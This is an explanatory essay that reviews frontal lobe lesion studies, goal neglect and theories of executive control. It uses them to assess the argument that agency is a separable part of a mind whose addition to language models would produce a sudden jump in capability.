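# Is agency a separable part of the mind? Frontal lobe evidence and forecasts of AI capability jumps

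## The question and the terms it needs

Damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain's outer layer, can leave a person able to describe a sensible plan but unable to carry it out. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox or the knowing-doing dissociation. Some writers on artificial intelligence see the same pattern in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have a great deal of knowledge but, in their view, little ability to pursue anything. Some of these writers forecast that if the ability to act is a separate component, and the models lack only that, then adding it could make them much more capable very quickly.

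One early and well-documented patient is an accountant known as EVR. Surgeons removed tissue from the underside and the lower inner surface of both his frontal lobes. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that afterwards he could not do his job adequately or organise his life, and even fairly simple tasks took him hours. Yet his IQ stayed above 130, and he scored well on verbal fluency, a test of how many words a person can produce that fit a rule, which clinicians use to look for this sort of trouble. He may have done well because tests in a clinic come with clear rules and requirements that an ordinary working day lacks.

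The paradox is famous but not well studied. Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results and found 28 relevant documents. Six of the seven case studies among them predated 2000, and four of the nine journal articles published since then were position articles that relied on a few old cases and sometimes on one another. Newstead and colleagues do not doubt that standard tests miss real deficits. But a few cases like EVR's show only that the pattern occurs and provide very little evidence of how common it is among people with frontal damage.

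### The forecasting argument

In steps, the argument from the patients' condition to a jump in AI capability runs as follows.

1. Language models have extensive knowledge and reasoning ability but little agency.
2. Agency is a separate part of a mind, distinct from knowledge and reasoning.
3. That part is cheap to add to a language model.
4. So adding it would release, all at once, capability that the models already have but cannot use.

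Agency in this argument means the capacity to start acting, hold a goal over time, plan towards it and correct course. It implies nothing about consciousness or free will. The unused capability in line 4 is often called "overhang". The forecast is testable only if a "sudden jump" means a gain well above the earlier trend within a short period that the forecaster states in advance. Otherwise, almost any improvement could count.

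People who like the comparison with patients do not all accept the same premises. Herd (2023), in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, compared a language model on its own to a person with excellent automatic language processing but no executive function. Executive functions, or cognitive control, are the processes that direct other mental processes towards a goal. Herd thought the early attempts to add the missing capacities looked fairly easy to extend, which is roughly premise 3. Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, are firmer on premise 2. They liken the leading models to prefrontal patients who still have knowledge but can no longer act on it. They conclude that agency will not emerge from more training and that engineers must build it as a distinct executive layer.

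The mathematician David Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, also describes language models as "missing the frontal brain lobe", but his account does not support premise 3. He notes that human agency takes about twenty years to develop, through slow growth in the brain's long-range connections and through experience and mistakes, and he considers building it into AI a huge project. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, holds that there is "something special" about agency or goal-seeking, which she says humans and mammals clearly have, but she adds that she does not totally understand what it is. I suspect much of the confidence in premise 2 comes from this same sense that agency is special, without a full understanding of what it is.

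Evidence from brains bears only on premise 2, and only for human minds. Lesions can help to show whether people's capacity to act is separable from their knowledge and reasoning. Premise 1 is a claim about language models, which can be tested by giving them tasks. Premise 3 is about engineering costs, which evidence from patients cannot settle. Line 4 also depends on two assumptions that the premises leave out: that the models lack nothing else they would need, and that a half-working version of agency is worth little. If a half-working version already brings part of the benefit, the gains will come in stages.

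### Four components of agency

Agency has four components that can, at least on paper, fail one at a time.

Initiative means starting to act or think without an outside prompt. People with akinetic mutism, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, are awake but hardly move or speak.

Goal maintenance is keeping a goal active so that it guides behaviour even when nothing in view is a reminder of it. When this fails, the result is goal neglect, in which a person does not act on a requirement they understand and can repeat. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, Z.P., with damage near the very front of the brain. Researchers asked him to respond to occasional targets while he did another task. He missed more targets than healthy people did, yet he could recall the instructions accurately.

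Planning is working out which steps lead to the goal, and in what order. Chau and colleagues also describe an architect with frontal damage who scored average or better on a wide range of tests. Given a realistic interior design task, he could use his knowledge to structure the problem, but he made no further progress towards a solution. In another study, 18 patients with damage at the front tip of the brain generally managed a standard, well-structured planning puzzle, but did poorly when they had to plan a trip for an imaginary couple within time and cost limits.

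Monitoring means comparing what one is doing with what one meant to do, and correcting any mismatch. *Brenda Milner*, an account of the neuropsychologist's work, describes a test in which patients had five minutes to draw as many abstract doodles as they could. Patients with right frontal lobe damage drew few, often broke the rule by drawing recognisable things such as stick people, and tended to repeat similar designs.

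These examples are not clear-cut. The doodling patients also produced very little, which could be a failure of initiative. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay that divides agents into its own four features, says that in a single unified agent such features might exist "in some intertwined mess" and may or may not be separable. Some evidence suggests a split between making a plan and sticking to it. A conference abstract in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* reports that patients with left frontal damage did badly on a test of managing several small tasks because they broke its rules, although their strategic approach was preserved.

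### Why "frontal" and "executive" are different words

A groove called the central sulcus runs down each side of the brain and marks the back edge of the frontal lobe. According to Mumford, the strip just behind the groove, in the parietal lobe, receives touch signals from the body, and the strip just in front of it sends signals to the muscles. The prefrontal cortex lies further forward and has a large role in planning. Its foremost tip is the frontal pole. Anatomists use "lateral" for the outer side of the prefrontal cortex, "medial" for the inner face where the two halves of the brain meet, and "orbital" for the underside above the eye sockets.

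"Frontal" therefore refers to a place in the brain and "executive" to a kind of function. *Neuropsychology of prefrontal cortex* warns against using the words interchangeably, because regions outside the prefrontal cortex contribute to executive functions and the prefrontal cortex also does things that are not executive. For example, Stuss (2011), in *Functions of the Frontal Lobes*, assigns the regulation of emotion and behaviour to the lower inner and orbital parts of the prefrontal cortex. So a patient with frontal damage who fails at an errand may have lost something other than an executive function, and a low score on an executive test does not show where the damage is.

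The distinction also reveals a problem with Mumford's phrase. Broca's area, which has a major role in producing speech, is in the left frontal lobe, so fluent writing would be unusual in a patient missing the whole lobe. The comparison works better if it is limited to certain prefrontal functions, but those functions then need to be specified.

### Lesions, dissociations and modules

A lesion is an area of damaged tissue, for instance after a stroke, an injury or tumour surgery. In a lesion study, researchers compare people who have damage in one area with healthy people and, ideally, with people who have damage elsewhere. This can show that people do worse at a task without a particular brain region, whereas a brain scan can show that the region is active during the task. Loring and Meador, in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, trace the method's background to a nineteenth-century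 dispute. The phrenologists Franz Joseph Gall and Johann Spurzheim assigned each mental faculty its own place in the brain, while Marie-Jean-Pierre Flourens held that brain tissue was largely interchangeable. Paul Broca and then Carl Wernicke showed that producing and understanding language depend on particular areas. Researchers still disagree about whether control has its own area.

A dissociation is a case in which one ability suffers and another survives. EVR's case is a single dissociation, because his everyday organisation collapsed but his IQ did not. A single dissociation might only reflect general damage, which could show up first in everyday organisation if organising a life is harder than taking an IQ test. A double dissociation, in which other patients show the reverse pattern, makes that explanation much less likely, because neither task can be the harder one for everybody. *Brenda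 Milner* contains a clear example. Patients with left frontal damage had low verbal fluency but normal recall of verbal material, while patients with damage to the left temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, had normal fluency but poor recall.

A module is a part that does one job and can be damaged or changed without much effect on the rest. A double dissociation does not prove that there is one. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites work from 1993 in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced a double dissociation by damaging a small artificial network that had no separate modules.

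Nor does a module need an address. Young (2018) reports on a study by Ryan Darby and colleagues, who mapped the lesions of 28 people with impaired volition, including people with akinetic mutism. The technique, lesion network mapping, asks which regions a damaged spot normally works with, and it traced the loss of volition to a network of connected regions instead of a single spot. A function can thus be separate in the sense that matters for premise 2 while its machinery is scattered. (Darby and colleagues use "agency" for the feeling that a decision was one's own, which is a different thing from the capacity to act.)

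### How a language model comes to act

In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. If it gave the fragment that actually came next a probability of *p*, its error, or loss, is −log *p*. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average loss over a very large amount of text. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. *The Resource Frame*, an essay on how AI differs from evolved creatures, notes that nothing in these objectives rewards a system for keeping itself going. The essay also allows that models can learn to represent goals and behave in goal-directed ways, so the absence of a built-in drive is weak support for premise 1. Herd observes that in ordinary chat the user does much of the executive work by having the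 goal, judging the answer and deciding what to ask next.

A scaffold is software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Herd described roughly how AutoGPT, an early and well-known example, worked. The user typed in a goal, and a script prompted the model to break it into sub-goals. For each sub-goal, the model chose an action, such as searching the web or writing some text. The script then called the model again to judge whether the sub-goal was complete, and the system either retried or moved on. The software saved notes from earlier steps in files and pasted the relevant ones into later prompts. None of this changes the model's parameters, which is why a scaffold looks like the easy addition described in premise 3. But AutoGPT also got stuck in loops and wandered off its task, so the loop alone had evidently not supplied everything that was missing.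 Herd compared these failures to the effects of damage to the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, which are structures deep in the brain that help to select actions.

Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A model might attempt a programming task many times, running code and reading the error messages. An automatic test checks each result, and the training procedure makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Unlike adding a scaffold, this training changes the model's parameters. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) draws a related contrast between control outside the model and integrated agents, which bring more of the control inside the model and learn directly from action and feedback. If a model acquires agency in the second way, there may be no identifiable added part.

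An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a one-half chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then run the system on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In a common form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*)), where *a* and *b* are estimated from the data. The horizon is the value of *t* at which this chance is one half, which occurs when log *t* = *a*/*b*. A system with a one-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, so it can't be trusted with them, and its own running time may be longer or shorter than an hour. The horizon is also an imperfect measure of agency, because a system may reach a longer one by keeping to its goal better or by knowing more and making fewer mistakes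 at each step.

### Four views of control

Researchers disagree about what frontal patients have lost. One view is that a separate supervisory system oversees habitual behaviour and steps in when habit is not enough. Another identifies control with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when stored knowledge is little help. This view ties control to the multiple-demand network, frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task. Stuss argues that there is no central executive, only several distinct processes in different frontal regions, including energising behaviour, setting up a task and monitoring it. Other researchers think control arises from the cortex, the structures beneath it and the connections between them working together, rather than from a part of its own.

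## The view that control is a separate system

*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) bases a theory of control on the observation that people do most things in a day without much thought. It proposes that well-learned actions mostly run automatically, and that a second mechanism, now called the supervisory attentional system, intervenes when routine is likely to lead to a mistake. If an injury can damage this system and leave the routines intact, a patient might keep a lifetime of skills and still not do what they set out to do. Of the four views, this one most directly supports premise 2, the claim that agency is a separate part of a mind.

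### How the model works

The basic unit of the model is the schema, a stored routine for an action such as braking a car. Schemas form hierarchies. Deciding to drive activates a driving schema, which activates schemas for steering, stopping and overtaking, and these activate smaller ones for changing gear or signalling.

Each of these schemas has a level of activation, and its action starts when the level passes a threshold. The level rises when a higher schema passes activation down, and when the scene matches the schema's trigger conditions, as a red light does for braking. Motivation also adjusts it, more slowly, to favor long-term goals. Schemas that can't run together inhibit each other, which magnifies small differences in activation, so a schema with a slight lead tends to end up as the only one above its threshold. Norman and Shallice call the process contention scheduling. One of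 their examples is a typist writing "very". The left middle finger can start moving towards the "e" while the left index finger is still on its way to the "v", but the index finger also types the "r", so it has to type the "v" and the "r" one after the other.

This lower level doesn't need an overseer. In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, Cooper and Shallice later modeled it on a computer as a hierarchy in which routine actions compete for activation.

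The supervisor sits above the competition and can do only one thing to it, which is to raise or lower the activation of particular schemas. It can't select an action directly. Norman and Shallice give no equation, but their description amounts to this:

activation = input from higher schemas + match with the scene + motivation + supervision − inhibition from rivals

The supervisor controls only the fourth term. It is slow, can't handle much at once, and can make a practised skill clumsier. According to Norman and Shallice, people need it when they plan, make decisions or troubleshoot, when an action is new, poorly learned, dangerous or technically difficult, and when they have to overcome a strong habit or resist temptation. They report that one of them had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but ate the cake when his attention briefly lapsed.

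### What goes wrong without a supervisor

Norman and Shallice borrow another example from the psychologist James Reason. A man went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had stopped to put on his gardening boots and jacket. To illustrate the model's explanation with invented numbers, suppose the plan to drive gives the driving schema 5 units of activation, and the sight of the boots gives the gardening schema 6. Because the two schemas inhibit each other, gardening's lead grows until the gardening schema passes the threshold. If the man had been paying attention, the supervisor might have added 2 units to driving and taken 2 from gardening. Driving would then have led 7 to 4, and he would have gone to work.

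This man's lapse was temporary. If his supervisor no longer worked, he would be in the same position all the time, and the model predicts that he would make two kinds of error. If gardening were much more strongly activated than anything else, he would keep digging until he finished or something switched the activity off, even though he could tell anyone who asked that he should be at work. Neuropsychologists call this perseveration, which means continuing an action after it has stopped being appropriate. If the garage also contained a half-mended bicycle and a stack of old newspapers, and everything in view activated its schema about equally, no action would stay dominant for long, and he would drift from one thing to the next depending on what caught his eye. *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* (Werner-Seidler, Dahm and colleagues,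 2020) mentions a clinical form of this capture by objects, called utilisation behaviour, in which a patient acts on an object because the object prompts the action, not because the action serves a goal.

Clinicians had long described patients with frontal damage as both rigid and distractible, which sounds contradictory. The model's most attractive feature is probably that it explains both with a single failure.

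The evidence available in 1980 was indirect. Norman and Shallice argued that the problems they expected from a broken supervisor resembled those other researchers had already seen in patients with frontal damage. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires a person to sort cards by one feature and then switch to another, these patients tend to keep using the old feature even when the examiner tells them it is wrong. The Stroop test requires a person to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, which means suppressing the habit of reading. One study found that frontal patients had more trouble with it than any other group. Norman and Shallice also noted that some frontal patients try to solve a problem without first assessing it.

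### Three patients and two new tests

Some patients whose daily lives were in disarray passed the standard tests, which is a problem for this argument. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tried to detect such patients' difficulties with tasks closer to those of an ordinary day. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, they reasoned that standard tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. On the supervisory view, an examiner who sets the goal and says when to move on does much of what the patient's supervisory system would otherwise have to do.

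In the Six Elements Test, the person has 15 minutes for six simple tasks. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* used a version with two tasks each of picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. The examiner explains that there is not enough time to finish everything, that the person should attempt all six tasks, and that there are rules about the order in which they may switch between them. After that, the person gets no cue to switch. In the stroke version, the score is based on how many tasks the person attempts within the rules.

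In the Multiple Errands Test, a person goes around real shops with a list of errands and a list of rules. One later version had six things to buy, four pieces of information to find and a point at which to check in. The examiner records tasks the person failed to do, rules they broke, instructions they misunderstood, and times they could have been more efficient. There are also hospital versions. The one in *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients* includes collecting an envelope from a secretary, buying a postcard and a bottle of water, and using the internal phone.

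Shallice and Burgess tested three people whose head injuries had involved prefrontal structures. All three had severe difficulties with both tests, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. Yet all three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and Shallice and Burgess could rule out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. Two of the three also did well on a variety of other tests of frontal function. (Some later accounts describe all three as otherwise unimpaired on executive tests, which overstates the result.)

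They proposed that the patients could form an intention but could not reactivate it after a delay unless something in front of them signalled it. Someone doing sums may intend to move on to dictation in a few minutes, but nothing about the sums reminds them to switch, so they have to remember unprompted. In the 1980 model, the patient keeps doing sums because the supervisor never boosts the schema for dictation. Werner-Seidler and colleagues retell another of Shallice and Burgess's examples, in which a man with a frontal injury missed a clinical appointment. Someone found him playing golf on a nearby course, and he seemed unable to explain why he was there.

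This explanation is narrower than the original theory, which made the supervisor responsible for resisting habits as well as for planning. If there were only one supervisor and these patients had lost it, all of them should have struggled with card sorting too. In *Strategy application disorder*, Burgess (2000) reports striking dissociations between tests of juggling several tasks and two of the most common executive tests, card sorting and verbal fluency. He concludes that researchers have to divide executive function at least enough to separate the abilities these tests measure. So the 1991 cases are better evidence that some kind of control is separable from language and intelligence than that there is a single supervisor.

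### From three head injuries to groups of patients

Three cases are very few, and head injury is a poor way to find out what a particular region does because a serious blow can damage many places, including some that a scan does not show clearly. Tranel and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, point out that Shallice and Burgess described the lesions only briefly. It is unclear whether the lesions included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is the lower inner surface and the inner part of the underside of the frontal lobes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) nevertheless list the study among reports of ventromedial damage, which seems more definite than the original descriptions allow.

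The accountant EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, is a better case in this respect, because his ventromedial damage came from an operation. He had been prudent and responsible at home and at work until surgeons removed a tumour when he was 35. Schneider and Koenigs discuss him alongside patients who became so emotionally shallow, impulsive and irresponsible that doctors compared them to psychopaths. Someone might fail to run a household because they lose track of the goal halfway through a task, or because they no longer care enough about the consequences. Only the first would be a failure of goal maintenance, and we can't tell from EVR's history alone which was true of him.

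Tranel and colleagues adapted both tests to study groups instead of single cases. They compared nine people with ventromedial damage on both sides, from strokes or the removal of benign tumours, with three other groups. The errands took place in a shopping mall, and the participants without brain damage did not know the area.

| Group | People | Average errors on the errands | Average tasks attempted on the Six Elements Test |
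|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 9 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Prefrontal damage elsewhere | 8 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Damage outside the prefrontal cortex | 17 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| No brain damage | 20 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The ventromedial group made significantly more errors on the errands than the healthy group and the group with damage outside the prefrontal cortex, but not significantly more than the group with prefrontal damage elsewhere. The evidence that the ventromedial region matters more than its neighbours is therefore weaker than the averages suggest. The differences on the Six Elements Test were not significant. Healthy people also made more than three errors each. Tranel and colleagues conclude that the gaps were too small for either test to be much use in diagnosing individuals.

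Two findings about the other tests give the supervisory view stronger support. The groups did not differ on card sorting or any other standard measure, including IQ. Among the 34 people with brain damage, neither IQ nor memory scores correlated significantly with performance on the two lifelike tests. But card sorting and a test of switching between letters and numbers did correlate with some of the scores on the lifelike tests, accounting for roughly 20 to 35% of the variation, so the lifelike tests partly measure the same thing as the conventional ones.

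Alderman, Burgess and colleagues (2003), in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, tried a simpler form of the errands on patients typical of those clinicians see. It distinguished neurological patients from healthy people well, even after they accounted for the groups' difference in IQ. Together with the mall study, this makes it hard to dismiss the 1991 results as three odd cases, although Burgess acknowledges that good single cases remain rare. Controlling for IQ may not settle the matter, because IQ is a broad measure and lower fluid intelligence fully accounts for frontal patients' deficits on some executive tests, such as card sorting, though not on the Hotel task, a relative of the Six Elements Test. The studies also implicate different regions. Burgess's candidates are the anterior cingulate, on the inner surface, the area around the frontal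 pole, and the right outer side of the prefrontal cortex, and there may be no single site.

Emotion complicates the mall study, as it does EVR's case. Tranel and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that emotional disturbances account for a substantial part of the everyday problems that follow ventromedial damage. Some of the nine may have known which errand was next but reacted badly to the crowd, and an error count doesn't distinguish that from losing the intention.

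### What reminders do

Reminders test more directly whether patients have lost the knowledge they need for a task. A reminder that contains none of that knowledge shouldn't help if they have lost it, but it might if they still have it and the goal has stopped guiding what they do.

Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002) used a modified Six Elements Test, known as the Hotel task, in *Rehabilitation of Executive Function*. The person has 15 minutes to do some of each of five hotel jobs, such as making up guests' bills, sorting coins, proofreading a brochure and putting conference labels in alphabetical order. Finishing them all would take more than an hour, so the best plan is to spend about three minutes on each. In some versions, the person also has to press a button at two set times to open and close the hotel's garage.

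Ten people with brain injuries did worse on the task than volunteers of similar age and IQ. They often carried on with one job and left too little time for the others, or never started them. Manly and colleagues then added occasional tones, which were meant to interrupt the patients and prompt them to think about their overall goal. With the tones, the patients improved significantly and no longer differed significantly from the volunteers on important measures, though a study of only ten patients can't show that they had caught up completely. The tones carried no information about bills or coins, so the patients already knew what they needed to know to do the jobs and divide up their time. The tones seem to have given them an occasion to return to the goal while they were busy with something else.

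The effect can also be large in daily life. *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient* (Fish, Manly and Wilson, 2007) describes R.P., a 60-year-old woman with damage to both frontal lobes from a brain haemorrhage at 42. Her intelligence and memory were average, and she did well on card sorting. But on the Hotel task she attempted only two of the five jobs, although she could state the aim correctly before and after. At home she took about five hours to get ready in the morning. Fish and colleagues wrote that she could not get past "knowing" what she should be doing and "wanting" to do it.

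They compared a checklist of the stages in her routines, with boxes to tick, and a pager that sent 14 short messages a day, such as "bath time". Her husband kept a diary of the results. R.P. filled in the checklists diligently, but they made no difference to her mornings and saved about 13 minutes in the evenings. The pager cut about 61 minutes from the morning routine and 37 from the evening one, and she took her medication without prompting from her husband. When the researchers took the pager away for a week, her performance went straight back to its old level.

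Both the pager and the checklist reminded R.P. what she should be doing, so missing information can't explain why the pager worked better. Fish and colleagues suggest that the pager's bleep could interrupt her, whereas she probably looked at the checklist only when she had already paused. They also consider the possibility that the messages felt as if they came from another person and she wanted to comply. She had eventually stopped using an electronic organiser that she programmed herself, which also fits this explanation. Reminders did not always work, though. The examiner repeated the aim halfway through the Hotel task, and R.P. still attempted only two jobs.

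*Keeping the goal in mind* (Spiers, 2008) discusses a different patient, whom Elisa Ciaramelli had reported on that year, who had trouble finding his way around his home town. He had ventromedial damage on both sides and still knew the town well, but he did very badly when he had to describe routes between places there. He improved substantially when Ciaramelli gave him the name of the destination or prompted him at intervals to repeat it to himself. The same thing happened when he walked through the town. On about two-thirds of his failed attempts, he ended up somewhere familiar from his old job or hobbies. This is close to what Norman and Shallice would predict, because in their model the strongest habit takes over when nothing holds it back.

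However, a neutral visual signal, shown to this man about as often as the reminders, did not help him, whereas tones with no content helped Manly's patients. The most likely reason is that Manly's tones prompted patients to think about their goal, which could work only if they were able to recall it. The man who got lost had poor working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time, and he may have forgotten his destination altogether. R.P. could state her goal throughout and still didn't act on it. Both patients failed to maintain a goal in a broad sense, but the causes may differ, and R.P. is the clearer case of goal neglect.

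Goal neglect also occurs in people with no known lesion. Werner-Seidler and colleagues gave 30 people with depression and 30 who had never been depressed a computer version of the Six Elements Test, in which the tasks were personal and either positive or negative in tone. Everyone could recall the instructions at the end. With positive tasks, hardly anyone in either group missed one. With negative tasks, the depressed group missed about one of the six on average, while the others missed none. At least half of the depressed participants also missed none, so a minority produced that average. The same person might therefore keep to a goal in one setting and neglect it in another, so a poor score doesn't by itself show that the supervisory system is damaged.

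### Is the supervisor a little person in the head?

An old complaint about theories of this type is that they explain how a person controls their actions by putting a smaller person inside who does the controlling. Norman and Shallice responded to a version of this complaint from the psychologist Alan Allport, who had criticised theories of attention for assuming a general-purpose central processor of limited capacity. They agreed with much of his criticism and replied that their supervisor does far less than such a processor would. The schemas contain the skills, and most conflicts between them are resolved without the supervisor. It only adjusts their activation, and practice reduces the need for it.

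The reply works for routine action but is less convincing for everything else, because Norman and Shallice also assume a mechanism that has information about the person's varied needs and capacities, monitors the schemas and can start the construction of new ones. Those abilities are a large part of what a theory of agency should explain. They add that an act of will depends on a prior "mandated decision" to attain a particular end. Their model describes how a person's goal can prevail over a habit, but explains little about how the person arrives at the goal.

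Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, show that at least the part about overruling habits needs no little person. They built an artificial agent out of two neural networks. Each network produces a policy, which gives the probability of every possible action in a given situation. One policy, π₀, serves as a simple default, and the other, π, can overrule it. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

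E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

Here E[R] is the agent's expected reward. L(π₀) is the number of bits needed to describe the default policy, so training favours a simple default. L(π | π₀) measures how far the other policy departs from the default, so a departure has to bring in enough reward to outweigh its penalty. The number λ sets how heavily the two penalties count.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often than the other. Both networks had the same size and connections and received the same inputs, but only the overruling network came to represent the current goal. The default network learned to ignore the cue. When the researchers disabled the overruling network, the agent always headed for the more frequent destination, much as Ciaramelli's patient ended up at places he used to visit often.

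So a supervisor can consist of ordinary trained parts, with no inner agent directing it. This shows that such a design is possible, but it isn't evidence about how brains are organised. Moskovitz and colleagues started with two networks, penalised complexity in only one, and let the other make the final decision on each action, which is more power than Norman and Shallice gave their supervisor. The goal also came from outside, as a cue. They trained the two networks together, so the overruling network was never added to a finished set of habits, yet it was easy to remove.

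## The view that control is fluid intelligence

Shallice and Burgess's three patients scored well on intelligence tests, and results like theirs are the main reason to think that control is separate from intelligence. The psychologist John Duncan argues that such tests measure the wrong kind of intelligence. In his view, frontal damage usually reduces a person's ability to solve new problems, and many failures of control come from this loss. If he is right, agency is much harder to separate from reasoning than premise 2 requires.

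### One process for every new task

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor, *g*, contributes to all of them. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test is

score = λ*g* + *s*

Here *s* is whatever is specific to that test, and λ, the test's loading, measures how heavily the score depends on *g*. If everything is in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Roca, Parr and colleagues give a loading of 0.81 for the Culture Fair, a test of problem-solving with geometrical figures, so it should correlate at about 0.4 with a test whose loading is 0.5. The tests with the highest loadings tend to be tests of fluid intelligence.

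To explain what *g* does, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) propose in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* that any task with several steps needs a mental control program. The program divides the task into parts and, for each part, assembles the relevant facts and rules and shuts out the rest. Someone cooking an unfamiliar dish, for example, has to attend to the scales while weighing the flour and ignore the oven temperature until later. Every task needs some such program, which would explain why all tests correlate. Fluid intelligence tests would best measure the skill of building these programs because each new problem needs a new one.

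*Binet's Error*, a later review of theories of intelligence, describes these programs as setting up a hierarchy of goals, maintaining the goals and monitoring progress towards them. Duncan's single process therefore covers planning, goal maintenance and monitoring, which are three of the four components of agency. It doesn't obviously cover the fourth, initiative.

Duncan places this process in the multiple-demand network, whose regions lie on the outer and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes and along a groove in the parietal lobe. In the corresponding regions of monkey brains, single cells change what they respond to when the task changes, as one would expect of a general-purpose controller. But activity in a region doesn't prove that the region is necessary, so the theory also needs evidence from lesions.

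### What the older tests missed

For decades, researchers reported that frontal patients often had a normal IQ. Baddeley and Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, put this down to the type of test. The Wechsler scale, which is popular with clinicians, averages scores on diverse subtests. Each subtest may depend on *g* only weakly, but the average measures it well in healthy people because averaging many rough measurements reduces the error. It works less well after an injury because some subtests, such as vocabulary, mostly draw on stored knowledge, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence. A patient who learned what "reluctant" means at school can probably still define it, and will get credit for that even if new problems have become much harder.

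The Culture Fair has four timed sets of puzzles, in which the person continues a series of figures, finds the odd one out, fills a gap in a grid and solves problems about spatial relations. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices uses only grids. Each item shows a pattern of shapes with a piece missing, and the person chooses it from eight options. The short form that clinicians often use has 12 items.

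Baddeley and Duncan report on three patients with major frontal lesions, clear behavioural problems and Wechsler IQs of 126 to 130. On the Culture Fair, they scored 30 points lower on average. Some drop was likely, because people picked for a very high score on one test usually score closer to average on the next. But *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) reports that Duncan's group found no gap like this when they compared the two tests in five patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. Baddeley and Duncan also tested seven people with frontal head injuries who were not chosen for high IQs. Their Culture Fair scores averaged 11 points below those of healthy people of similar age, background and reading ability.

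So a normal score on an older IQ test is weak evidence that a patient with frontal lobe damage has intact reasoning. This applies to many classic cases behind the frontal lobe paradox.

### Goal neglect, trial by trial

Baddeley and Duncan mention a clear case of goal neglect, in which a man with string and scissors was told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed this out, he carried on while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it." Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) argue in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* that goal neglect also happens to healthy people, mostly those with low fluid intelligence.

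Lapses like the one with the scissors are too unpredictable to study easily, so Duncan's group designed a task that produces them more often. Baddeley and Duncan describe it. Each trial begins with an instruction to watch left or watch right. Thirteen pairs of characters then appear in the middle of a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds, with the two characters side by side. Some pairs are letters and some are numbers, and the person has to read out only the letters on the side they are watching. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears for a fifth of a second. A plus means "watch the right side from now on" and a minus means "watch the left". The last two pairs are always letters, and they show whether the person has obeyed the sign.

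If a trial starts on the left and the sign is a plus, the person should read out the right-hand letters from the last two pairs, but someone who neglects the rule keeps reading the left-hand ones. The sign requires a switch on only half the trials, so someone who ignores it will still be right on the other half. The researchers therefore grouped the trials in fours and passed a group only if the person got at least one switch trial and one non-switch trial right.

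Out of 90 healthy adults, 15 failed all three groups in the first block of trials, and 14 of those 15 stayed on the side where they had started. Everyone could still repeat the rule at the end of the block, and the table had a paper marked PLUS on the right and one marked MINUS on the left. In the second block, the researchers asked half the participants about the sign after every trial. Seven of the 15 then began to follow the sign, and people who had got the task right once rarely failed again.

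Five of the seven patients with frontal head injuries failed the first block, compared with 15 of the 90 healthy people. But the healthy people weren't matched to the patients' low Culture Fair scores, so this comparison can't show that low fluid intelligence fully explains the patients' failures.

Among the 90 healthy adults, almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the population average on the Culture Fair failed, and no one who scored more than one standard deviation above it did. But few people were at either extreme, and the overall correlation was only 0.38. In a second group, of 41 people aged 60 to 70, failing correlated at 0.54 with Culture Fair errors but at only 0.05 with vocabulary. When the researchers pointed out each mistake, everyone in this group eventually followed the sign, so they had been able to do it all along, just as R.P. was able to get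 ready faster once she had a pager.

The number of instructions seems to matter more than how hard each one is. Baddeley and Duncan had another 38 people do the letter task while also pressing a key whenever a dot appeared. In the first block, people who had heard about the dots before the letter task missed an average of 3.2 dots, and those who had heard about them afterwards missed 6.6. The correlation between missed dots and Culture Fair errors was 0.12 in the first group and 0.64 in the second. The groups were small, and Baddeley and Duncan wanted the result replicated.

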